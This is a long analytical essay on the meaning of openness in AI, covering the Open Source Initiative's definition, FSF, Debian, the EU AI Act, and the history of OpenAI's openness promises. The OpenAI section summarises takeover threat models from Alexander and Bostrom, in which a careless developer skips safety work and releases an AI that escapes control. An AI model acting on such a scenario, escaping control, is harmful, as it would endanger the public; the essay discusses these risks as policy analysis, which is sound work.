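The Open Source Initiative wants open source AI to exist in medicine, where privacy law can prevent developers from publishing training data. For example, a hospital that trains a model on 10,000 of its patients' scans might be barred from publishing the scans, but it could publish the weights, the code and a description of how it selected, labelled and processed the scans. A second hospital could then prepare its own patients' scans in the same way and train its own version. Neither hospital's model could qualify as open source if the definition required publishing the data.

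Copyright causes a similar problem on a larger scale. European law lets developers copy publicly accessible works for training unless the owners have opted out, but it does not let them republish the collection. A work can also be in the public domain in one country and under copyright in another, so a developer may be confident that it has the right to use a text but unable to promise the same right to a user abroad. The Initiative concludes that a strict rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, while proprietary developers trained on everything else.

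It also cites the volunteers who analysed existing systems for the Initiative and found the training and data-processing code more important for modifying a model than the data. It rejects Schneier's comparison with source code on the grounds that nobody programs a model in the ordinary sense, and that even its creators may be unable to repeat a training run reliably. This last argument is weak, because a training run that gives slightly different results each time still needs data, and the Initiative itself counts all legally shareable data as part of the preferred form. The legal argument, that developers can't release some data, is stronger, but it doesn't show that people could do without that data.

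### Too weak or too strict?

Bradley Kühn, policy fellow at the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that supports free software, attacked the definition in the week it appeared. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (Kühn, 2024), he objected that it does not ensure that the public can reproduce a system. He blamed a decision early in the drafting that a definition would be pointless if no existing system could meet it. In his view, this gave influence to companies that stood to gain if the Initiative declared their systems open source. He also asked why the Initiative had not involved the novelists, painters and musicians whose works developers train on.

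The Initiative replies that the 1998 definition also did not require that people be able to reproduce a program exactly, and only made it possible. But a programmer with a program's complete source could at least build a working copy, while someone with a description of 10,000 secret scans can't build anything until she finds 10,000 scans of her own.

The term "substantially equivalent" is also vague. If the first hospital's model detects 94% of tumours and the second hospital's detects 91%, the definition gives no way to tell whether they are equivalent. The Initiative will not decide either, because it reviews legal documents, not individual systems. Outsiders can do little to check a description of data they cannot see. Developers therefore largely judge for themselves whether they have described their data well enough.

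Kühn believed that free, public training data was the ideal, but he was not sure that it was the only acceptable arrangement, and he expected the best minds to need at least a decade to settle the matter. He wanted the Initiative to withdraw the definition and reissue the text as recommendations, and he planned to stand for its board on that single issue. The Initiative has not withdrawn the definition, and its website still carried version 1.0 in July 2026.

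Companies that release only weights have the opposite complaint. Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) quotes a Meta spokesperson who disagreed with the definition and said "there is no single open source AI definition", because older definitions do not capture the complexity of current models. Meta had an interest in that position, since Llama does not meet the definition. When some critics blamed the new definition for confusion about Llama, the Initiative answered in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that Meta had misused the term "open source" long before the definition existed.

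The stricter rule that Schneier and Perens prefer faces a more practical objection. In *Training data access*, another post on the Initiative's forum, a participant doubted that anyone could train a strong language model from scratch using only material under free licences, and feared that the category would contain little but toys and research models. Apertus 1.5, whose developers identified every training dataset, shows that a model can be trained entirely on data that outsiders can obtain. But such data may still include text whose authors have not granted the freedoms that Perens's rule requires, so Apertus is only a partial answer to the objection.

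### The Free Software Foundation and Debian

The Free Software Foundation published a preliminary position in the same month as the Initiative's definition. The position, as summarised in the foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2024), was that a machine learning application is free only if its software is free and its training data and related scripts respect users' four freedoms. Kooyman and Siewicz, two of the foundation's staff, added in *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications* that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as adjust it. They acknowledged that the non-software parts of a model have no equivalent of source code.

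The foundation would call the hospital's model "nonfree" because it does not want "free" to cover software that users cannot fully study. But FOSS Force reports that the foundation accepts that a developer may have valid moral reasons to withhold medical data, and that using the model could be "ethically excusable" if it helped to diagnose disease. The software would still have to be free, and users would need a reasonable way to train the model further or retrain it differently. The foundation and the Initiative could therefore agree on what the hospital should do and disagree only on what to call the model.

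By the spring of 2026 the Free Software Foundation was criticising licences that ban harmful uses, such as the one BigScience wrote for BLOOM. According to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses ... are Unethical and Nonfree*, the foundation listed what users need to control their computing, including the complete training inputs, the training settings, the trained model and the source code.

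Debian came close to an equally strict rule. Under Zhou's proposal in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), a model without its original training data or program would not meet the project's guidelines, even if its licence did. Debian would therefore be unable to put the model in "main", its section for free software. Eight developers seconded the proposal, which left open whether such a model could go in the section for non-free software.

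Hartman's rival option would have admitted weights if users had a practical way to modify them and the model's developer had no better way. Mahinovs (2025) suggested that Debian could endorse the Initiative's definition instead. But Zhou withdrew the proposal on 8 May 2025, because supporters of other views had had too little time to prepare and nobody knew how many existing packages the rule would affect. Hartman had mentioned two that might raise the issue, a backgammon program and the text-recognition program Tesseract. Hartman (2025) withdrew the alternative the same day in *Withdrawing my option*. It had not attracted enough seconds anyway.

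Debian's developers therefore never voted on the question. That November, the SFSCON talk *Why you cannot "apt install" an LLM (yet)* (2025) described the project as still rethinking its guidelines. A later resolution, *General Resolution: LLM usage in Debian*, concerns the use of language models in Debian's own work.

### The Model Openness Framework

The Model Openness Framework, which White and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids a single yes or no. It breaks a model into components and assigns one of three classes according to which of them the developer has released under open licences:

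- Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation, including a description of the data;
- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, evaluating and running the model;
- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training data, the code that prepared it, a research paper and weights saved partway through training.

The Initiative drew on this list when it drafted its own definition, and the components in its *Checklist to evaluate machine learning systems* come from the framework. The finished definition falls between Classes II and I because it requires the code used to prepare the data but not all of the data.

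DeepSeek-R1 shows how the two approaches differ. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model received a Class III rating in January 2025 because DeepSeek released the weights and described its training methods but did not disclose the training data. Such a model fails the Initiative's definition. The framework gives the developer credit for what it released, and its classes show what is missing, though readers who don't know them may notice only the words "Open Model".

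### The exemptions in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 attaches legal consequences to the term "open source". Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, follow a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A developer is exempt from the two documentation duties if it releases the model under a free and open source licence and publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. It must still follow a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

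The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 processor-hours. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, so a rough upper limit for the training is 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is not far below the threshold.

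A separate provision exempts AI systems under free and open source licences from the whole Act, unless they are high-risk, prohibited, or subject to its transparency rules, for example because they talk to people or generate images.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which licences qualify for the exemption. A licence may require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. It may not limit use to research or non-commercial purposes, impose extra terms above a certain number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Llama 2's limit of 700 million users breaks these rules, and Kimi K3's special terms for companies that sell access to models appear to break them too. Charging for access to the model also rules out the exemption.

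The Commission is nearly as strict as the Initiative about licences, but it is far more lenient about components because the exemption requires neither the training code nor the data. The Act separately requires a public summary of the training data for both closed and open models, but that summary does not have to be detailed enough for anyone to rebuild the model.

### Three models under six tests

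The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes the weights, training code and data for its OLMo family of language models. The table compares OLMo with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights have a permissive licence, and Llama 2, whose weights have a restrictive one. The Initiative's volunteers checked OLMo and Llama 2 while testing the definition, though the Initiative stresses that their results are not certifications. The other entries come from applying each test to what the developers have released.

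| Test | OLMo | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Initiative, 2024 | Passed the volunteers' check | Fails: no training code, vague data description | Failed the volunteers' check |
| Model Openness Framework | Up to Class I | Class III at most | No class: licence is not open |
| Free Software Foundation, preliminary criteria | Doubtful: includes web text that others own | Fails: no training data | Fails: no training data, restrictive licence |
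| Debian, Zhou's proposal (withdrawn) | Not excluded | Excluded from "main" | Excluded from "main" |
| Debian, Hartman's option (withdrawn) | Passes | Depends on how OpenAI modifies it | Fails: restrictive licence |
| EU exemption from documentation duties | Qualifies | Probably qualifies | Does not qualify |

Llama 2 fails all six tests, and it would fail most of them on its licence alone. The licence of gpt-oss-120b is acceptable, but the tests give different results for the model because they differ on whether its missing parts must be released. OLMo may not pass the Free Software Foundation's test, because publishing a collection of web pages does not give users the right to copy and change each page.

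The volunteers passed four other models or families: Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. They thought BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass with different legal terms. Besides Llama 2, they failed Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. The definition therefore excluded the best-known commercial releases of its time, which counts against the suspicion that the Initiative wrote it to suit the companies behind those releases. Kühn's charge that it was written around existing systems is harder to dismiss, since several passed.

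### Surveys of what developers release

In a 2024 survey, Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, tried to measure how open text and image models described as "open" were in practice. They graded more than 40 models as open, partly open or closed on each of 14 dimensions. Six concerned availability: the code, the training data, the base model's weights, the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned weights and the licence. Six concerned documentation, such as a research paper and a data sheet, and two concerned access through a software package or an API.

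In a 2024 paper, Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse found that many models described as open source were open-weight at best, and that developers often withheld information about training and fine-tuning data. OLMo and BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned version of BLOOM, ranked near the top for openness, and Llama 2 near the bottom. They warned European regulators against treating a model as open because of its licence alone. The AI Act's exemption for open source models comes close to doing this.

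Their ranking has its own weakness. If all 14 dimensions count equally, a model released with everything except its two sets of training data can still score 12. A model released with the data but no API, software package or peer-reviewed paper scores 11, although anyone who wants to inspect the data would prefer it. The grades on each dimension are therefore more useful than the total.

The survey dates from the period of Llama 2 and contains little about current models. Its successor, the European Open Source AI Index, began in 2025 and also grades availability, documentation and access separately. It covers more kinds of model, including those for speech and video, and its maintainers can add new releases.

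### Does open release bring open development?

None of these definitions requires a developer to accept help from outsiders. Open source software has no such rule either, but many people associate it with projects like Debian, where volunteers develop the software together. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of this collaboration happens in AI, using interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language model projects. The projects came from volunteer groups, research institutes, start-ups and large technology companies on four continents.

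One study found that collaboration on open models was selective and centralised in the early stages and became broader after release. This fits earlier research, cited in the study, showing that most open models follow a "develop-then-release" pattern, in which a company trains the model with little outside help, publishes the weights and leaves others to adapt them. People also collaborated on datasets, software, evaluation and computing resources, so outsiders could contribute test questions to a project even if they had no part in training the model.

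A few projects have opened the early stages too. BigScience developed BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, with contributors from 66 countries and 250 organisations. Marin, a newer project, does its research in public from the start, and outsiders can propose and review changes as they would for ordinary open source software.

Releasing a model seems, by itself, to attract users more than collaborators. Linåker and colleagues cite a finding that 1% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, account for 99% of downloads. Other studies they cite describe developers there as "nomadic" because they gather around a new model and soon leave for the next one. Many of those who stay ask for documentation or support instead of contributing improvements. The interviews cannot establish how common each pattern is, because they cover only 14 projects and the people who ran those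 projects had reason to describe them as open.

Open-weight models may be harder to improve collaboratively than open source software, partly because separate changes to the weights are hard to combine. If two programmers repair different lines of OpenSSL, its maintainers can usually accept both repairs. If two companies fine-tune the same model, one for medical questions and the other for legal ones, they may change many of the same numbers in different directions. Developers can try to average the two versions, but they cannot read the changes line by line to see whether they conflict. Outsiders who want to improve the original model together can more easily contribute to its data and code, but many developers of open-weight models do not release these.

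## The name OpenAI and openness as shared benefit

Definitions of open source AI disagree about which parts of a model a developer must release, but all of them require releasing something. OpenAI, however, has explained the "open" in its name to mean that everyone benefits from AI, even if one company keeps the code and weights private.

### What the founders promised in 2015

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI (2015) wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It said it would share any patents with the world, and that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code".

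The announcement encouraged researchers to publish but did not require it, and it did not mention open source licences or trained weights, or explain the name. Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes. He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone". People who adapted the work would not have to share their changes, so he seems to have had in mind something like a software licence without copyleft.

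The founders had already discussed exceptions in private. Altman wrote to Musk that June that they would need to keep discussing which work to open-source. In November he proposed bylaws requiring board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

Levy also asked whether open AI would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that many AIs, mostly used by decent people, could restrain a few bad actors, but that nothing could counteract a single AI far more powerful than the rest. The founders therefore saw publishing partly as a way to prevent a concentration of power.

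### Alexander's objection and Sutskever's email

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, attacked this plan six days after the announcement. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because skipping the tests saves years. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join him and give him a large lead. If he then publishes his designs, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless developer in the world determines how soon the AI is used.

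The argument assumes that a powerful AI is hard to control and that progress comes in a "hard takeoff", a jump from far below human ability to far above it. Alexander's example was an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and begun building a ring around the sun. He agreed that if progress were slow and control easy, the main worry would be who owned the AIs, and OpenAI's plan would make the most sense. Even then he doubted that the benefits were large, because governments can break up monopolies, and he did not think rich people's access to better software was a problem comparable to the risk of extinction.

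Progress so far has looked more like Alexander's slow case, because people have used and studied many AI systems of gradually increasing ability since the essay. A jump could still come later, and gradual progress is little evidence about whether AI is easy to control.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, defended open source AI against Alexander's essay in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He wanted to turn public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects, and asked how much computing the first human-level AI would need. If it needs a great deal, Dr. Amoral cannot simply run the downloaded plans on his own machine. That would weaken Alexander's argument about the danger from small groups, but not about the danger from a careless government or large company.

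On 2 January 2016 someone sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the essay's reasoning and concluded that OpenAI should "start being less open" as its work advanced. He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that "everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI after its built", but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

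OpenAI (2024) made the exchange public eight years later, but the main text of its post ends the quotation at that point. Sutskever had added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term" to help with recruitment. The announcement had not mentioned recruitment as a reason to publish. Researchers build their reputations on published work, so a laboratory that lets them publish can hire better people.

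### Bostrom's argument from the race

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the same problem in a report of 2016, which he published as a journal article in 2017. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom uses "openness" mainly for the prompt release of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. His central argument concerns the last stage of a race to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people:

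1. If every developer has the same algorithms or code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them can therefore work near the frontier, and the leader's advantage shrinks.
2. Some safety work may be possible only once the rest of the system is complete. Safety measures may also make the system less effective, for example a hundred times slower.
3. A developer with a small lead cannot afford such a delay or handicap, because a less careful rival will overtake it.
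4. The more rivals there are, the likelier it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.
5. Openness therefore makes it more likely that a developer can win only by giving up safety measures, which raises the risk of catastrophe.

Suppose the safety work takes six months. A developer with a nine-month lead can do it and still finish three months ahead. If openness has cut the lead to two months, a rival finishes four months before the safety work is done.

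This argument requires only that the safety delay be longer than the leader's advantage. It does not depend on a jump from cow-level to superhuman intelligence in a month, as Alexander's argument does. The weakest step in this argument is probably the first, because a company with far more computing power could publish its algorithms and still keep a long lead.

Bostrom also responds to Altman's hope that many AIs would keep each other in check. He writes that developers who build on the same published code may produce AIs with the same flaw, so that all of them fail together. Rivalry among AIs also wouldn't necessarily protect people, just as competition among modern humans did little to protect other hominid species.

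Bostrom also finds benefits in openness. It makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise advanced AI, and outsiders may notice risks that a developer's own staff no longer see. Openness may also bring the benefits of AI sooner. That matters a great deal to someone who cares mainly about people now alive, since almost 1% of them die each year, but much less to someone who gives future generations equal weight. Bostrom's overall concern about the race therefore depends partly on a moral judgement about whose welfare counts.

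The 2016 report, Bostrom (2016), *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, gives a separate verdict on each kind of openness:

| What a developer is open about | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | Mostly beneficial now; dangerous near the end of a race |
| Data | Much like source code, with added concerns about privacy |
| Safety techniques | Good, if they reveal little else |
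| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed: society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because it can build trust between rivals |

A laboratory could follow most of this advice while keeping its models secret, by publishing its safety methods and explaining who controls it but withholding the code. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, also asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and reported that even people who work on AI safety disagree about this.

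Bostrom considered a plan like Sutskever's, in which a project starts open and closes when the danger grows. He thought it could capture the early benefits with little downside, since anything published early would probably have spread anyway by the final stage. But he objected that a policy of openness that the developer can reverse is not "a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI". A credible commitment would give rivals less reason to race, because they would gain even if they lost.

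### The Charter and GPT-2

OpenAI's circumstances changed before its publishing policy did. According to OpenAI, its staff realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, far below the announced $1 billion. Musk left in February 2018 after he and the other founders failed to agree on a for-profit company.

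OpenAI published its Charter soon afterwards. Jack Clark of OpenAI attached it to his testimony to Congress on 18 April 2018 and described it as recent (Clark, 2018). The Charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It still published most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It would instead share more research on safety, policy and standards.

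This is close to Bostrom's advice on code and safety techniques. The Charter also addresses his worry about the race. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it if that rival comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years.

OpenAI also became less explicit about its plans and capabilities. American non-profits describe their mission in a yearly tax filing, and Willison compared OpenAI's versions and found that in 2018 it dropped a passage about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". The Charter's safety argument for publishing less research doesn't readily explain this change, because a laboratory can describe its plans without giving anyone the means to build a dangerous system.

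The language model GPT-2 was the first prominent test of the new policy. In February 2019 OpenAI described it in a paper but released only the smallest version, withholding the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale, and it cited the Charter's sentence about publishing less. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

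The reason had changed since 2016, when Sutskever's email was about a future AI that might escape control. The GPT-2 announcement was about people who might misuse an existing one. Staged release gave OpenAI time to watch for misuse, but it would help less against a hard takeoff, in which a small model's behavior is a poor guide to a large one's. OpenAI kept the general approach. According to index.vn, its 2026 principles refer to a "long-held strategy of iterative deployment", meant to let society deal with each level of capability in turn.

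When OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API in 2020, it gave the need for income as another reason for withholding a model. It has since released the weights of some models, including gpt-oss in 2025, so the explanation in Sutskever's email allows secrecy but does not require it.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024, alleging that it had become "a closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (complaint quoted in Fortune, 2024). OpenAI answered that Musk had understood from the start that its mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI", and cited his "Yup" as evidence. It argued that it was carrying out the mission by making its tools widely available, including a free version of ChatGPT that hundreds of millions of people used.

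The email is good evidence of what Musk accepted in January 2016, but weaker evidence of what the public or other donors understood, since they had read the announcement and Altman's interview but not the founders' correspondence. It also leaves room for dispute about timing, because Musk had agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but the email did not specify how close.

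Musk dropped the suit that June and filed another in federal court in August. By the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, the main issue was money. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI, accused Altman and his deputy of "shifting into a moneymaking mode behind his back", in the words of OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations were unconditional and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

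On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for his claims (Fortune, 2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims (DW). The verdict form covered only the deadline, so the jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region (The Decoder, 2026).

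### Is shared benefit a meaning of "open"?

People have used "open" for many kinds of access. A promise to spread the gains from AI fits that usage if one company would otherwise keep them. It also shares a motive with older uses of the word, which is to prevent the concentration of power. The British delegates of 1977 wanted open networks partly to weaken IBM, and OpenAI's founders wanted widespread AI partly to prevent Google from controlling it.

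A defender of Sutskever's explanation can argue that publishing code is only a means of sharing AI's benefits, and sometimes a poor one. Few people own the hardware to run a model with trillions of weights, but anyone with a phone can use a free chatbot. If the goal is to reach as many people as possible, offering a free chatbot may work better than releasing the model for download.

One objection to defining openness as shared benefit is that people can benefit from something without having access to it. A drug company can cure millions of people at a low price while keeping its formula secret. The patients benefit, but the formula is not open. OpenSSL's users can read and change its code, and the makers of rival computers could build products to a published network standard. A person needs no such power to benefit from AI, and might receive cheaper medicine or a cash payment without using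 the system.

The five questions for comparing meanings show the same difference. OpenAI's promise specifies what is open (the benefits) and to whom (everyone), but not what those people may do or on what terms, and the company can change how it distributes the benefits. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 still gave its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Meanwhile, OpenAI was restructuring, and the non-profit gave up almost three-quarters of its control to investors and employees. The promise was compatible with the company's structure both before and after the change. An open source licence would have given outsiders rights to the copies they held that no restructuring could remove.

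Sutskever's own wording also counts against his definition. He wrote that OpenAI should become "less open" as it approached its goal. If "open" meant that everyone benefits, he would have been proposing to share fewer of the benefits, which is the opposite of what he intended. He was using "open" in its ordinary sense of sharing research, and he redefined it in the next sentence.

Shared benefit is better understood as an aim that openness may serve than as another kind of openness. OpenAI can pursue that aim while keeping its models secret, and its founders had a serious safety argument for doing so. But people who ask whether a model is open usually want to know what outsiders can inspect, run or change, and they cannot learn that from a promise about who will eventually benefit from AI.

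## What openness in AI should mean: the arguments

Critics accuse a company of "openwashing" when it promises openness but gives outsiders little to inspect, run or change. Chuang and colleagues credit Michelle Thorne with coining the word in 2009 and quote her definition, "to spin a product or company as open, although it is not". She modelled it on "greenwashing", which means making a product look less harmful to the environment than it is.

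### What an accusation of openwashing has to show

Thorne's definition assumes that people can tell whether a product is open. People often can't agree on whether an AI model is open, and Paris and colleagues point out that this makes real cases of openwashing harder to identify. If accusers simply apply the definition they prefer, they show only that the company uses a different one.

A fair accusation of "spin" needs a standard that the company announced or that its audience had good reason to rely on. The accuser then has to show that the product fell short of that standard and that the company knew or should have known. Otherwise the company may just have made a mistake.

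By this test, the case against Llama 2 is strong. When Mark Zuckerberg invoked open source to promote the model in July 2023, software developers had relied on a definition of that term for 25 years, and the model's licence didn't meet it because it excluded some companies and uses. Meta later argued that there is no single definition of open source AI, but that doesn't answer the charge, because the same licence would have failed the existing definition for an ordinary program. The case against OpenAI's gpt-oss is much weaker. OpenAI described the models as "open-weight" and people could download the weights, so the only basis for an accusation is the "OSS" in the name.

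The audience and the date matter too. In 1992, Digital's customers understood "open" to mean standard interfaces, which OpenVMS had. By 2009 the word's usual meaning had changed, and the name led a FreeBSD user to wonder whether the system was open source, a confusion for which Digital is hardly to blame.

*Openwashing*, a blog post, quotes a passage about vendors that have no open source product and instead stress their "open standards" or "open API". Such a claim is true if the standard or API exists and outsiders may use it, but it is openwashing if the vendor is relying on buyers to take "open" to mean "open source".

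Chuang and colleagues write that "open" has gradually lost value as more companies misuse it. They also cite a more optimistic view from Pomerantz and Peek, who argued in 2016 that openwashing had drawn attention to the word and pushed communities to write stricter criteria. The history of AI fits their argument only in part, because the Open Source Initiative published its definition of open source AI after the dispute over Llama 2 but had started work on it in 2022, before Meta released the model.

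### The case from the word's many meanings

A developer accused of openwashing can reply that "open" has never had a single meaning. The argument runs as follows:

1. "Open" has named many different things, both in computing and elsewhere.
2. Nobody owns the word, and its earlier users have never been able to stop later ones.
3. A developer that releases weights or publishes an API gives outsiders something they would otherwise lack.
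4. The developer may therefore call the model open.

Paris and colleagues provide the best evidence for the first step. They searched three academic databases for English-language articles from 1980 to 2024 with "open" or "openness" in the title, and collected 555,216 abstracts. Removing duplicates and irrelevant entries, such as articles about opening a door, left 224,123. A computer program sorted these into 80 topics by the words they contained. The researchers then read abstracts from each topic, identified 98 distinct concepts of openness, and looked up at least five formal definitions of each.

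The concepts range from open markets to open surgery, and Paris and colleagues sorted them into three themes.

| Theme | What it covers | Example outside AI | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | Access, inspection, distribution, reuse and collaboration | Open surgery, in which an incision gives access to the organs | Downloadable weights |
| Freedom | Fewer obstacles, rules and boundaries | An open market without tariffs or quotas | A licence that bans no uses |
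| Inclusiveness | Fairness, diversity and the sharing of power | Open education, which gives more help to students who need it | Small groups that build on a powerful model |

Paris and colleagues found that scholars define openness in three ways: by a property of the open thing, by what people can do with it, or by the effect it should have. Having a published description is a property of a model, and anyone can check whether the description exists. Studying the model is an action, but most people lack the skill to do it, however much the developer releases. An independent audit is an effect, and it may never happen. Definitions of open AI mostly list actions. Paris and colleagues recommend using all three approaches, so that a developer cannot take credit for effects that never happen.

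In their reading, the discussion of AI emphasises access, inspection, reuse, freedom from interference and the spread of power. It mostly leaves out autonomy, fairness, diversity and "non-isolation", meaning that things can pass through a boundary whether or not anyone wants them to. An open fracture is open in this sense, and so is a model that reveals private details from its training data. They also want people to ask whether AI companies and the whole field are open, as well as individual models.

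These gaps differ in importance. Non-isolation is a useful warning, but nobody would want to require it. Autonomy is an odd item on the list, because Paris and colleagues themselves note that the Open Source Initiative's definition lets people reuse a system without asking permission. Fairness and diversity, like OpenAI's shared benefit, are aims that openness may serve. If a definition required them, nobody could tell whether a new model was open until they knew its effects. Paris and colleagues accept that some meanings of openness would be harmful if applied to AI, since freedom from interference could include freedom from regulation.

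Their survey supports the first step of the developer's argument, but a critic can object that meanings from other fields, such as surgery, are irrelevant to people choosing a language model. The developer can answer that "open" has had at least half a dozen meanings in computing alone, and that buyers in the 1980s coped with more than a hundred definitions of open systems.

One objection to the second step is that people can mislead others with a word nobody owns. The developer may reply that listeners can ask what is open. An engineer will ask, but a minister who hears that a country should support "open AI" may not know to ask.

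The third step is too broad because every product gives outsiders something, so a chatbot with a free website would count as open. The developer could avoid this by using "open" only for access that similar products don't offer, which is close to Chuang and colleagues' own definition. Downloadable weights would still count as open, but an API hardly would, now that most leading AI companies sell access through one.

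The argument therefore supports phrases that name the open part, such as "open weights" and "open API". It gives little support to "open" alone and none to "open source", which has its own history.

### The case from the 1998 definition

Defenders of the Open Source Definition start from that history. Their argument has four steps, and each has met an objection.

| Step | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
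| Since 1998 "open source" has meant that anyone may use, study, change and share a program. | Caldera used it for less in 1996, and nobody holds a trademark in it. | Words get their meanings from use, and companies and public bodies have relied on this one for decades. |
| People who hear "open source AI" expect the same freedoms. | Many people think it means only that they can see the code. | Developers and lawyers, who act on the term, expect more. |
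| A model without these freedoms misleads them. | Some uses of AI are so harmful that a responsible licence should ban them. | A developer may ban them and call the model something else. |
| "Open source AI" must therefore keep the four freedoms. | The freedoms don't settle which parts of a model to release. | Developers should release whatever people need in order to exercise the freedoms. |

The argument is strongest on licences. It rules out Llama 2, BLOOM and Kimi K3, whose terms restrict who may use them or for what, and the developers lose little because they can still accurately call their models "open-weight". It is less helpful with gpt-oss, which has an acceptable licence but no published training data. The final reply returns to the dispute over whether people need the data to study and change a model, and the 1998 definition cannot settle that.

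An argument from usage can also weaken if usage changes. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Models with available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. That year, for the first time, people downloaded open-weight models without such data more often than models that met the Open Source Initiative's definition.

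Part of the fall may come from a change in which models people download, from small ones that mostly classified or compared texts to ones that generate text, images and video. Still, if most models that people meet as "open source" lack the data, the phrase may come to mean a model without its data. Defenders of the definition can argue that this is a reason to insist on it now, before the older meaning is lost.

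### Does open AI spread power?

Suppose a developer satisfied every definition and released the weights, code and data under a free licence. Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, argue that this would still leave power over AI in few hands. An earlier version of the paper, Widder, West and Whittaker (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, sets out more of the reasoning:

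1. At its most open, AI offers transparency, reuse and extension. Outsiders can examine a system, put it to their own purposes and build on it.
2. Building a large system from scratch, or running one for many users, also takes resources that only rich organisations have, and these are nearly always companies.
3. Large companies can turn openness to their advantage by setting the standards that others follow, benefiting from unpaid contributors and using the language of openness to influence regulation.
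4. Openness alone therefore doesn't disturb the concentration of power in AI, and talk of openness often makes it worse.

Few people dispute the first step. A critic of the second can point out that a newcomer doesn't have to build from scratch. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, argues that even partly open resources can spread technology, lower costs and build skills, so that firms outside the leading group can learn and perhaps compete. He expects this to continue because the leading firms open their models strategically, as part of a contest for global leadership. But he remains critical of those firms' power. A company that builds on another developer's weights also depends on that developer for the next version.

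It also has to run the model. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. The most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure or computing, which 27% mentioned. That seems to support Widder and colleagues, but teams that had given up on open models were no more likely to mention cost than teams that still used them. They complained more about day-to-day operation, which Mozilla blames on a lack of good tools, and someone could supply better tools without owning a data centre.

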